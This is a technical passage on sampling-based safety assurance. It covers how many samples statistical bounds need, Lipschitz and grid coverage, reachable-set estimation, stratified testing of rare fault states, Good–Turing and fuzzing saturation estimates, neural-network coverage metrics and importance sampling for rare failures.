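The DKW inequality covers every threshold on a single measured quantity at once. If F(y) is the true probability that the quantity is at most y, and F̂(y) is the share of samples for which it is, then

P(the largest gap between F̂ and F exceeds ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

so N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples are enough. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues got the larger of the two sample counts for SAVER, their verification toolbox, from this inequality, and the smaller from the scenario approach. The scenario problem has one fitted quantity, the distance by which to move the edge of the safe set so that every sampled output lies inside. The single most extreme output therefore determines the answer. The toolbox uses a factor of about 1.58 where the simplified formula above has 2,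 which gives the 12,510 samples for its small test network. The exact condition needs only 6,905.

SAVER drew 3,800,452 samples for the DKW method, which produced a more useful answer than the scenario approach. The goal was to shrink the original safe set, a circle of radius 20,000, while keeping 99.9% of outputs inside. The scenario approach reduced the radius to about 16,200, and DKW reduced it to about 770. The network's inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no average, so a circle that includes the most extreme sample has to be very large.

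However, the DKW inequality guarantees only 99.8% for the smaller circle, because the circle contains 99.9% of the sampled outputs and the inequality allows an error of 0.1 percentage points. With the same samples, the exact binomial method would guarantee about 99.89%.

The gap is wider in SAVER's test of TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. The system failed the requirement that the aircraft stay within 1 metre of the centreline at least 90% of the time, so SAVER calculated how much to widen the limit. The DKW method gave 1.9 metres after 381 simulator runs, which took two hours, but with a permitted error of 10 percentage points this guarantees only 80%. The scenario approach required 126 runs and gave 2.25 metres, which does guarantee 90%.

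### From one state to its neighbours

All these bounds allow the conditions to fail at a small share of states. This is a serious gap for a barrier certificate, because the system may repeatedly pass through those states.

A Lipschitz constant can close the gap. Let g(x) measure how badly the certificate's conditions fail at state x, so that they hold when g(x) ≤ 0, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. Suppose no state is further than ρ from a sample, and the worst sampled value of g is μ. Moving from a sample to any state near it can raise g by at most Lρ, so if

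μ + Lρ ≤ 0

the conditions hold at every state, with no tolerance and no error risk. If L = 10 and μ = −0.5, for example, every state has to be within 0.05 of a sample.

The engineer can check this inequality only after fitting the certificate, because μ comes from the fit. If the inequality doesn't hold, the result is inconclusive, and the engineer needs a finer grid or a better certificate. If the margin is half as large, the samples have to be twice as close together, which takes 2ᵈ times as many, where d is the number of state variables.

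The simplest way to keep every state close to a sample is to divide the region into equal cells and sample the centre of each. With 21 values per coordinate, as in the aircraft example, that takes 4.08 × 10⁶ points in five dimensions and 1.67 × 10¹³ in ten. Even with more points, the ten-dimensional grid leaves some states farther from a sample. If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, the corner of a cell in d dimensions is √d/42 from the centre, which is 0.053 in five dimensions and 0.075 in ten. Keeping every state within 0.05 of a sample takes 23 values per coordinate in five dimensions, or 6.4 × 10⁶ points, and 32 values per coordinate in ten, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ points.

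Random samples can also support a claim about every state, though with an error risk δ. Suppose the scenario approach shows that g exceeds μ at no more than 1% of states. If g exceeded μ + Lr at some state, it would exceed μ everywhere within a distance r of that state. If every such neighbourhood holds more than 1% of states, this would contradict the scenario result, so g can't exceed μ + Lr anywhere. The smallest neighbourhoods are those around the corners of the region. For uniform samples in a unit square, a corner neighbourhood holds 1% of states when r is 0.113. In ten dimensions, r would have to be more than 1, the full width of the region. Reducing r to 0.113 there would mean lowering the 1% to about 8 × 10⁻¹³, which takes more than 10¹³ samples.

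A grid uses more samples than necessary where the conditions hold by a wide margin, since larger cells would do there. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) describes a method that samples only where samples are needed. It proposes a candidate Lyapunov function, a certificate that a system settles down over time, and checks it region by region, so the samples don't have to be evenly spaced. The number of samples this saves depends on how much of the whole region has a wide margin.

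### Recovering the set of reachable states

An assessor can estimate the system's reachable set instead of looking for a certificate. This set contains every state that the system can occupy at time T after starting in a given initial set. To estimate it, the assessor simulates the system from random starting states and collects the endpoints. The usual guarantees limit the probability that a new endpoint falls outside the estimate, so the estimate can still miss a small region of reachable states that is unsafe.

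Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, calculate how many samples it takes to get the shape itself right. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. Their analysis rests on three main assumptions:

- The system follows fixed equations whose Lipschitz constant is at most L, with no outside control input.
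- The initial set has no thin spikes, so every point in it lies in a ball of some minimum radius that fits inside the set.
- The sampling density is nowhere less than a fixed fraction of the uniform density.

Together these conditions ensure that every part of the reachable set has a reasonable chance of containing an endpoint. Two trajectories that start a distance a apart are at most a·e^(LT) apart at time T, so all starting states within r·e^(−LT) of a given one end within r of its endpoint. Because the initial set has no thin spikes, those starting states fill at least a minimum volume. A uniform random start lands among them with probability at least (r·e^(−LT)/2R)ᵈ, where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set.

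Covering every such neighbourhood gives an upper bound on the number of samples. For uniform sampling, with A = e^(LT)·R/r, every reachable state lies within r of the estimate with confidence 1 − δ if

N ≥ (4A)ᵈ · (d · ln(8A) + ln(1/δ))

This holds for any estimate that includes all the sampled endpoints. It covers only one direction of the Hausdorff distance, because the estimate may extend beyond the reachable set. How far it extends depends on how the assessor fills the space between endpoints.

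Liu and colleagues also prove a minimax lower bound, which applies to the best possible method in its worst case. If

N < ½ · (A/2)ᵈ · ln(1/(2δ))

then for any method of estimating the reachable set, there is a system meeting the assumptions for which the error exceeds r with probability greater than δ. The proof uses two systems whose reachable sets differ by more than 2r but whose endpoints are hard to tell apart. No single estimate can be within r of both sets, so a method that got both right would be able to distinguish the systems from too few samples.

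When the radius R of the initial set is ten times the target accuracy r, LT = 1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 213 samples in two dimensions and 7.3 million in six. The upper bound is about 163,000 in two dimensions and 5.8 × 10¹³ in six. Liu and colleagues describe the bounds as matching apart from logarithmic factors because both grow at the same rate as r shrinks. But the ratio between them also contains a factor of 8ᵈ, so in six dimensions the bounds only place the required number of samples between millions and tens of trillions.

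The lower bound is for the worst case and assumes independent samples, so it doesn't cover adaptive sampling, in which earlier endpoints guide the choice of new starting states. Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of sampling on a simulated robot arm with two, three or four links (four, six or eight state variables). They measured how the error shrank as N grew and fitted a power law to the results. The table uses the fitted exponents to show how many times larger N must be to halve the error.

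| State variables | Rate in the worst-case bound | Uniform random starts | Adaptive starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 64 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 256 | 65 | 23 |

The arm was easier than the worst case, but each extra link still greatly increased the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. Judging by their exponents, though, the scaling also seems to have improved over the range they tested, since the error fell faster as N grew with adaptive sampling. The scaling still depended on dimension.

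### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

These guarantees for every state require an upper limit on L, and assessors usually don't know one. For a neural network with known weights, they can calculate a limit by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a difference between inputs. The product is often much larger than the true value, and a tenfold overestimate multiplies the number of grid points by 10ᵈ. A physical plant with unknown equations has no weights to analyse, so the assessor has to use physics or estimate L from data.

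*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a common method of estimating L. The engineer draws n pairs of recorded transitions, divides the distance between the next states in each pair by the distance between the starting points, and keeps the largest ratio. The engineer repeats this m times, then fits the m largest ratios with a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the maximum of a quantity that has an upper limit. The fitted upper limit is the estimate of L.

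Like any slope computed from samples, the estimate misses a small steep region that no sample falls in. A steep region a tenth as wide as the state space in each of ten coordinates fills 10⁻¹⁰ of the volume, and a million random samples have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it. The assessor wanted L to rule out unexpected behavior between samples, but an estimate of L from data is trustworthy only if there is no such behavior.

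*Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) derives three of the four Lipschitz constants it needs mathematically and estimates only the fourth from data. The paper explains that this estimate is certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited data, and that an estimate from limited data comes with a confidence level. If the true constant is twice the estimate, a grid that just met the condition needs 2ᵈ times as many points in d dimensions, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

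Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, work out how quickly such an estimate can improve. They study systems with random behaviour, where the relevant constant limits how fast the probability density of the next state changes as the current state changes. To estimate the density, they replace each data point with a small bell curve of width h and add the curves together. Wide curves blur the true slope, which causes an error proportional to h². Narrow curves leave few data points under each one, which causes a random error proportional to 1/√(N·h^(2d+2)). The best compromise makes h proportional to N^(−1/(6+2d)), and the total error then shrinks in proportion to

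N^(−1/(3+d))

where N is the number of samples and d is the number of state variables. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data with two state variables and 8,192 times as much with ten.

This rate describes what happens as N becomes very large, so an assessor can't use it to work out how many samples are enough for a given error. It also assumes limits on the second and third derivatives of the density, so to find out how steep the density is, the assessor must already know something about how sharply its slope can change. Zhang and Soudjani acknowledge that a precise error bound would need a guarantee for estimates of the third derivatives, and those are harder to estimate than the slope.

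To avoid using a Lipschitz constant for the drone's motion, Smith and colleagues simulate random pairs of nearby starting states with the same control inputs and record the largest separation at each time step. Finding that maximum is a scenario problem with one fitted quantity, so a new random pair exceeds it with probability at most ε. The resulting limit holds for most pairs, but unlike a Lipschitz constant, it doesn't support a claim about every state. Their proof also applies ε to each time step separately, although their certificate needs the limits to hold at all steps. Over 50 steps, the chance that at least one limit fails could be as high as 50ε.

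Another option is a weaker guarantee that covers one step at a time. Wu and colleagues take this approach because they argue that long-run guarantees generally can't be obtained for a random system with unknown equations and no known Lipschitz constant. One-step certificates give little assurance about long runs, since a 99% chance of staying safe at each step can mean only a 37% chance of staying safe over 100 steps.

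### Structure that replaces samples

Knowing how a system works can reduce the number of samples needed far more than a better statistical bound can. The clearest case is a linear system, whose next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the state, u is the control input, and A and B are unknown matrices. With ten state variables and two control inputs, as few as 12 steps from a single run can determine both matrices exactly, whereas a grid would need 10¹³ points. This requires noise-free measurements and a run varied enough to satisfy the rank condition. Samari and colleagues describe extensions to noisy data and to some nonlinear systems, such as those with polynomial equations.

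Knowing a system's equations can also reduce the sampling needed. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) study systems with known equations but random disturbances whose distribution is unknown. They enforce the certificate's conditions at every state by calculation and use samples only for the disturbances. If a machine has ten state variables but a single source of random disturbance, the samples have to cover only one dimension.

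Engineers can sometimes split a large system into weakly connected parts, certify each part and combine the results. Suppose a plant has two units with five state variables each, and each unit receives one signal from the other. A grid for one unit then has six dimensions, five for its state variables and one for the incoming signal. With 21 values per coordinate, the two grids have about 172 million points in total, roughly 1/100,000 as many as a grid for the whole plant. To combine the two certificates, engineers must also prove something about the connection, for example that a disturbance shrinks as it passes back and forth between the units.

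Monotonicity can remove the need for a grid. A system is monotone if it preserves order, meaning that when one starting state is at least as high as another in every coordinate, its trajectory stays at least as high. Samari and colleagues list chemical reaction systems, biological systems and transport networks among the examples. If the reactor is monotone and unsafe only above some temperature, the engineer needs only one run, from the starting state with the highest permitted value of every variable, because every other trajectory stays at or below that one. A second run from the lowest state gives a lower bound, and the two runs bracket every trajectory however many state variables there are.

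If the monotonicity assumption is wrong, the guarantee can fail without any warning in the data. Suppose the reactor's temperature rises with the feed rate at first, because more material reacts, but falls at high feed rates because the cold feed cools the mixture. Runs at the lowest and highest feed rates both stay cool, while a run in the middle overheats. If the engineer tests only the two extremes and assumes the reactor is monotone, he or she will wrongly certify every feed rate between them. More runs at the extremes would not reveal the overheating.

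A false assumption of linearity is just as hard to notice. If a ReLU network controls the plant and every recorded state lies in a single region where the network is linear, the data may fit a linear model perfectly and satisfy the rank condition, even though the model is wrong outside that region.

An engineer can test for monotonicity by running pairs of ordered starting states and checking that they stay in order. One pair that changes order disproves it. But if 29,956 random pairs all stay in order, the engineer can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 pair in 10,000 changes order. To use monotonicity for a claim about every state, the engineer needs to show from the chemistry that every pair stays in order. The designer of a ReLU network can guarantee monotonicity by using no negative weights between its layers.

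## Checking whether rare abnormal states have been covered

Only about three of the 29,956 random readings used to support the reactor claim are abnormal. If the network labels all three correctly, solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05 gives p = 0.63, so with 95% confidence we can rule out only failure rates above 63% among abnormal readings. Abnormal readings are so rare that even the broken network that labels everything normal meets the overall tolerance.

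Random sampling can produce better evidence about abnormal states, but only with a very large sample. To show with 95% confidence that the network mislabels at most 1% of abnormal readings, engineers must test it on 299 abnormal cases without a failure. A random sample needs about 3 million readings to include that many on average, and labelling them at two minutes each would take about 100,000 hours.

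The assessor may also want to see each of the 50 kinds of abnormal state at least once. Each kind makes up 1 reading in 500,000, so the chance that all 50 have appeared after n readings is about

(1 − e^(−n/500,000))⁵⁰

which reaches 95% at about 3.44 million readings. By then each kind has appeared seven times on average, but at least one has probably appeared only once or twice. Seeing a kind once is very weak evidence about it. After a single correct label, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability for that kind is 95%.

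### Sampling each kind separately

Stratified sampling avoids most of this work. The assessor divides the states into groups, called strata, and tests a chosen number of cases from each, however rarely those states occur in operation. The table compares this with a random sample large enough to have a 95% chance of containing the necessary cases.

| Goal | Random readings | Chosen cases |
|---|---|---|
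| See all 50 abnormal kinds at least once | 3.44 million | 50 |
| Limit mislabelling to 1% of all abnormal readings | 3.28 million | 299 |
| Limit mislabelling to 1% in one particular kind | 164 million | 299 |
| Limit mislabelling to 1% in every kind | 178 million | 14,950 |

The assessor can combine strata to support the overall claim as well. If p_N and p_A are the failure probabilities among normal and abnormal readings, then

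p = 0.9999 · p_N + 0.0001 · p_A

When p_A is at most 1%, abnormal readings add no more than 0.000001 to p, which leaves 0.000099 for normal ones. Verifying that normal readings stay within this limit takes 30,256 of them without a failure. Together with 299 abnormal cases, they support both the overall limit of 1 in 10,000 and the 1% limit for abnormal states, with about a hundredth of the readings random sampling needs. Using two tests doesn't reduce the confidence below 95%, because a network that breaks either claim must exceed the limit in at least one stratum, where it has at most a 5% chance of passing.

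The 299 abnormal cases should contain the kinds in their real proportions, about six of each. Even then, the 1% limit applies to the average over all 50 kinds, so a network could meet it while mislabeling half the readings of one kind if it made no errors on the other 49. If one of the kinds is a runaway temperature, the plant's operators will probably want a separate limit for it.

Setting a separate limit for each kind takes 299 cases per kind. If the assessor accepts the network only when it passes all 14,950 cases, the 95% confidence applies to all 50 limits together. If the assessor instead publishes a list of the kinds that passed, each bad kind could be listed by chance, so being 95% sure that the whole list is right takes 688 cases per kind. Requiring the network to pass every case also rejects many good networks. A network that mislabels 1 in 1,000 readings of every kind has about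 a 1 in 3 million chance of passing.

Stratified sampling requires the assessor to know the strata in advance and to have a supply of cases from each. Engineers can't wait for a plant to produce 299 runaway temperatures, so they use simulation or fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault in the equipment or its signals. How far the results can be trusted depends on how closely these cases resemble real faults. The overall failure probability, p, also depends on how common each stratum is. If abnormal states made up 1 in 1,000 readings instead of 1 in 10,000, they could add ten times as much to p, although the limits within each stratum would stay the same.

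### Kinds of state that nobody has listed

An assessor can't choose cases from a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. But the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a random sample gives a clue to how much the sample has missed.

Suppose kind x has probability p_x. The chance that it appears exactly once in n independent readings is n · p_x · (1 − p_x)ⁿ⁻¹. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, dividing by n and adding up over all kinds gives the average value of f₁/n:

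E[f₁/n] = Σ p_x · (1 − p_x)ⁿ⁻¹

The same sum gives the average total probability of the kinds still unseen after n − 1 readings, because kind x is unseen with probability (1 − p_x)ⁿ⁻¹ and then contributes p_x. So f₁/n estimates the probability that the next reading belongs to a kind not yet seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. If we set each reading aside in turn and check whether its kind appears among the rest, f₁/n is exactly the share of readings whose kind does not.

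If 30,000 reactor readings include six abnormal kinds, each seen once, the estimate is 6/30,000, or 0.0002, which means the network will meet an untested kind of state about once in 5,000 readings. That is twice the failure rate that the claim allows, but it does not contradict the failure-free result, which limits failures to about 0.0001. A network that failed on all the unseen kinds would probably have failed on at least one of the six that did appear.

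The estimate is rough because it is based on only six kinds. The invented plant's 44 unseen kinds have a total probability of 0.000088. The estimate is more than twice that because the sample happened to contain six abnormal readings, when three would be typical. As a rule of thumb, the random error in f₁ is about its square root, which is 40% of f₁ when f₁ is 6 and 4% when it is 600.

A guarantee that covers every possible distribution is much weaker. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For 30,000 readings, that corresponds to a typical error of 0.0045, which is 45 times the reactor's tolerance of 0.0001. Reducing the error to that tolerance would take about 62 million readings. The worst case occurs when a large share of the readings appear only once, so it is too pessimistic for a plant where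 almost all readings are normal.

There is also no better formula that is accurate in percentage terms for every distribution. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves this with distributions whose kinds come in pairs, each pair half as common as the one before. One kind in each pair has a quarter of the pair's probability and the other has three quarters. Suppose a sample contains the first kind of some pair but not the second, and nothing from any rarer pair. The unseen probability is 1.4 times as large if the first kind has the quarter share as it is if the first kind has the three-quarters share. The sample can be identical in both cases, so no estimate can be close to the truth in both.

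The Good–Turing estimate becomes accurate in percentage terms when probabilities fall off slowly enough that large samples continue to reveal many rare kinds. But applying this result to a plant's faults requires assuming that the faults nobody has seen also fit this pattern.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If all six abnormal readings belong to one kind, "abnormal", no kind has appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero. If every distinct combination of sensor values is a kind, almost every reading is the only one of its kind and the estimate is close to 1. A useful definition groups states in which the network is likely to behave alike, and choosing those groups requires knowledge of the plant and the network. The assessor should settle the definition before looking at the data, because it is easy to lower the estimate afterwards by merging a few kinds that appeared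 only once. Finer definitions make each kind more uniform but also rarer, so they need more data.

### Driving scenarios as a set of cards

Developers of automated vehicles have the same problem with rare traffic scenarios. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) describes a proposed framework for approving such vehicles that requires test scenarios to adequately cover the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive. Calculating a sample size from that requirement means choosing how rare a scenario must be before it can be ignored.

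Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, propose a way to do this. They treat scenario types, such as a lane change or emergency braking, as picture cards in a set that someone is trying to complete by drawing at random. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. The method has four steps:

1. Count how often each known type occurs in recorded driving.
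2. Add one imaginary type that nobody has seen, give it a chosen probability, and scale the others down to make room.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws by which 95% of the simulations have completed the set.

If the developer has recorded more scenarios than this without finding a new type, Hauer and colleagues conclude that no type at least as common as the imaginary one is missing. They tried four lists of types. One list of six came from real traffic data, and they made up or extended the other three. The table gives their results next to the failure-free formula.

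| Probability of hidden type | 15 highway types | 45 highway types | 6 city types | 30 city types | Failure-free formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,991 | 3,001 | 3,063 | 46,007 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,966 | 30,312 | 29,988 | 47,876 | 29,956 |
| 0.00001 | 332,544 | 333,595 | 299,330 | 299,600 | 299,572 |

Most of the simulations match the formula, because waiting for one rare type is the same calculation as waiting for one rare failure. The number of known types hardly matters. The list of 30 city types needs more draws in the first two rows because some of its known types are as rare as 0.0001, and the simulation continues until those appear too. These extra draws are unnecessary, since the developer has already seen those types. The two figures near 333,000 are about 11% too high. They match a hidden probability of 0.000009, so the simulation may have used a rounded number.

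The method assumes that the list lacks only one type, but a real list may lack many. For the reactor, a sample of 30,000 readings would support the conclusion that no type with a frequency of 0.0001 or higher is missing, even though about 47 of the 50 abnormal types are missing.

Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden probability is difficult to choose and that the number of types depends on how an algorithm or a person groups the recordings. The method also requires independent samples from everywhere the vehicle will drive. They point out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in mountains.

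### Software paths as species

Security testers look for crashes by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to an ecologist's survey of a forest. Each input is like an animal, and the path it takes through the program's code is like its species. Ecologists' methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed can therefore be used to estimate how many paths fuzzing has missed.

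Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading image files. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths and no crashes. Of those paths, 447 had been taken by only one input each, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the estimate was below 1 in a million.

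Böhme also uses the Good–Turing estimate as an upper limit on the chance of a crash, since the first input to crash the program will belong to a new species. The estimate is more useful for measuring how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach. If the inputs are independent, the failure-free formula gives a much lower limit on the chance of a crash, about 5 in 100 million with 95% confidence after 63.6 million inputs without one. The Good–Turing estimate also isn't a confidence limit, because it can be zero when some behaviour is still unseen.

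A related formula, called Chao1, estimates the total number of species. With S species seen so far, of which f₁ have appeared once and f₂ twice, the estimate for a large sample is

S + f₁²/(2f₂)

After 12 hours f₂ was 70, so the estimated total was about 6,370 paths, of which the fuzzer had found 78%. After 24 hours the estimate had dropped to about 5,200, with 98% found. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate of the total. Statisticians designed Chao1 as a lower limit on the number of species, so a tester who takes "98% found" literally may stop too early.

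Part of the difficulty is that AFL adapts by keeping inputs that reached new paths and varying them, which changes the probabilities that the formulas treat as fixed. One lucky input can lead to hundreds of new paths. In Böhme's tests on six programs, the estimated totals came within 10% of the reference values after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes later research showing that existing estimates of the risk remaining after adaptive fuzzing are significantly too low. An assessor who chose the reactor network's next tests based on earlier results would face the same problem.

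### When more tests stop finding anything new

Testers often stop when further tests no longer reach new parts of the program, a point they call saturation. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, calculate in advance how many random tests this should take. They record each test as a list of which of the program's k statements it executed. They then imagine a learner that uses these lists to sort the statements into ones that every test executes, ones that no test executes, and the rest. Three options for each statement make 3ᵏ possible descriptions of the program. By a standard result in learning theory, the learner's description is right for at least a share 1 − ε of new tests, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of tests m satisfies

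m ≥ (1/ε)(k · ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

One example is a short program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. It has 16 blocks of code, and with ε and δ both at 0.1 the formula gives 199 tests. When the sides are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, one triangle in 100 is equilateral, and in the reported run the first one appeared at test 112. With sides from 1 to 100, only one triangle in 10,000 is equilateral, but the formula still gives 199 tests, which have about a 2% chance of including one. The guarantee still holds because a description in which the equilateral code never runs is right for 99.99% of tests.

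The formula is therefore a poor guide to rare states. Suppose the reactor's 51 kinds of state (one normal and 50 abnormal) take the place of statements, and ε and δ are both 0.05. The formula then gives 1,181 readings, but about 89% of samples that size contain no abnormal reading. Reducing ε to 1 in 500,000, the frequency of a single abnormal kind, raises the number to about 29.5 million, more than eight times the coupon-collector count.

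The formula worked well for ordinary code coverage. Walkinshaw and colleagues generated random tests for 7,198 Java classes, ran the number the formula gave, and then ran twice as many. For 99.7% of the classes that completed the experiment, doubling the tests changed coverage by no more than 10 percentage points. The 22 exceptions were mostly larger classes, and Walkinshaw and colleagues suspect that they contain code that runs only under rare conditions. Doubling the tests made similarly little difference to the number of deliberately planted faults they caught.

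They also examined 32 files from a driving simulator and a driving system. A full set of 2,400 simulated drives added at most one percentage point to coverage, yet it executed only 9% to 64% of the statements in each file. Some of the remaining statements may be unreachable in any drive, but running more drives of the same kind cannot show whether they are.

### Coverage inside the network

Counting executed statements is little help in judging how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because a typical network runs the same code for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's internal units, or neurons, that a test set covers. A neuron is covered if at least one input drives the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. Together, the 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of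 the neurons in three networks, while the test set for a malware detector covered 100%.

Tests can cover every neuron and still miss a failure completely. The network with the narrow bump, described earlier, has three ReLU units, which turn on at the bump's beginning, middle and end and stay on for all larger inputs. With a threshold of zero, a single test anywhere to the right of the bump covers all three, although the output there is correct. Only the combination of units that are on distinguishes the bump, since on its rising side the first unit is on and the other two are off. Some later criteria use combinations, but the number of possible on-off combinations doubles with every added unit.

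Experiments have mostly failed to find a useful link between neuron coverage and the ability to detect faults:

- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that several coverage measures rose and fell together but had little relation to how well networks resisted altered inputs.
- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. For a measure based on pairs of neurons, coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of inputs designed to fool the network, so sets with more of these inputs tended to have lower coverage.
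- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of distinct faults that test sets revealed and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator.

Some evidence suggests that coverage can help find failures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that searches guided by coverage find fewer defects than searches that use the network's gradients, which show how small input changes affect the output. But retraining on the failures from gradient searches did not repair the defects that coverage searches found, so the two methods seem to find different problems. That is a reason to use both, but it doesn't mean that a high coverage score is evidence that few failures remain.

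Surprise adequacy measures how unfamiliar an input is to the network. One version records the activity of the neurons in a chosen layer and calculates its distance from the closest activity pattern produced by a training input. Another calculates how likely the activity is under the distribution of activity produced by the training data. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into intervals, often 1,000, and reports the share that contain at least one test input.

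A high surprise value can help an engineer find unusual reactor readings that deserve a closer look. A low value is less reassuring, because it depends on what the network responds to. If the network ignores the temperature sensor, its internal activity may look the same during a runaway temperature as on a normal day.

### Predicting which faults a test set will find

*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) uses measures like these to predict what share of a network's faults a test set would reveal, before anyone labels the set. To define faults, it takes all the training images that the network gets wrong and groups them by visual similarity. Each group counts as one fault, and a test set detects that fault if it includes at least one image from the group.

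They then draw many subsets of different sizes from the training data and record each subset's score on some measure and the share of faults it detects. A curve fitted to these pairs converts the score of a new test set into a predicted detection rate, with a range of uncertainty. They must repeat the process for each network, because the same score can correspond to very different detection rates. A score of 0.8 corresponded to detecting 20% of the faults on one network and 80% on another.

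A mutation score gave the most accurate predictions. To calculate it, a tool makes altered copies of the network, for example by shuffling some of its weights or switching off some neurons. The score rises with the number of copies that mislabel test images the original gets right, and with the number of image classes in which they do so. Across eight combinations of networks and image collections, its predictions had a typical error of 9 percentage points, compared with 17 for distance-based surprise coverage and 18 for a measure of variety in the inputs. The likelihood-based version of surprise coverage was too inaccurate to use.

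Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also found correlations of 0.99 or more between surprise coverage and fault detection in the training data, which seems to contradict the earlier negative results. Test-set size probably explains much of the difference. Their subsets detected anywhere from almost none of the faults to almost all of them, and larger subsets score higher on both measures, so subset size might have predicted the detection rate nearly as well as surprise coverage did.

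The main weakness for rare abnormal states is the definition of a fault. The list of faults comes entirely from mistakes on the training data. In their experiments, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assign each mistake on the test data to the closest existing group, so a new kind of mistake counts as an old one. They also assume that the training and test data have similar distributions. If the reactor's training data contain no stuck valves, a test set without any could still get a predicted detection rate close to 100%.

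## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Failure-free tests put an upper limit on the failure probability, but sometimes an assessor needs an estimate of the probability itself, for example to compare two versions of a network or to add up the risks of a whole plant. If the assessor estimates p by the observed failure rate in n independent tests, the relative error is the standard deviation given earlier divided by p:

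√((1 − p)/(np))

When the failure probability p is small, the relative error of an estimate from n random tests is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. At p = 10⁻⁶, that means about 100 million tests, which would take 190 years on one computer if each test were a one-minute simulation.

### Drawing failures more often than they occur

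Importance sampling reduces this number by testing mostly cases that are likely to fail, then correcting for having done so. The correction comes from rewriting the integral for p. If π(x) is the density of the operating distribution and q(x) is any other density, multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

p = ∫ 1[x is a failure] · π(x) dx = ∫ 1[x is a failure] · (π(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx

The last expression is an average over inputs drawn from q. The assessor can therefore draw n inputs from q and estimate p as

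p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[xᵢ is a failure], with w(x) = π(x)/q(x)

If q produces a failure a thousand times more often than π does, that failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased (its average over many repetitions equals p) as long as q can produce every failure that π can.

Suppose the reactor network labels all normal readings correctly and mislabels 1% of abnormal ones, so p = 10⁻⁶. If the assessor makes half of the test readings abnormal, each abnormal reading has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and 1 test in 200 fails. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes 19,900 tests instead of 100 million. This is much like stratified sampling, but importance sampling can shift probabilities gradually, without dividing the states into groups.

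The best possible q is the distribution of the failures themselves (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). Every draw would then fail and have a weight of exactly p, so one test would give the answer. Nobody can use this q directly, because its formula contains p, but practical methods try to approximate it.

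Getting close becomes harder as the number of random quantities grows. In a simulation with T time steps, the weight is a product of T ratios, one for each step's random disturbance. If the ratios are independent and the square of each averages 1.1, the square of the weight averages 117 after 50 steps and about 13,800 after 100. The estimate can then depend on a few runs with very large weights. Delecki and colleagues limit this problem by choosing each disturbance according to the system's current state, so a simulated pendulum gets pushed in the direction it already leans. On four test systems, their estimates were more accurate than those from plain sampling and other kinds of importance sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling for language-model outputs as rare as 1 in a billion.

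### Reaching a rare failure in stages

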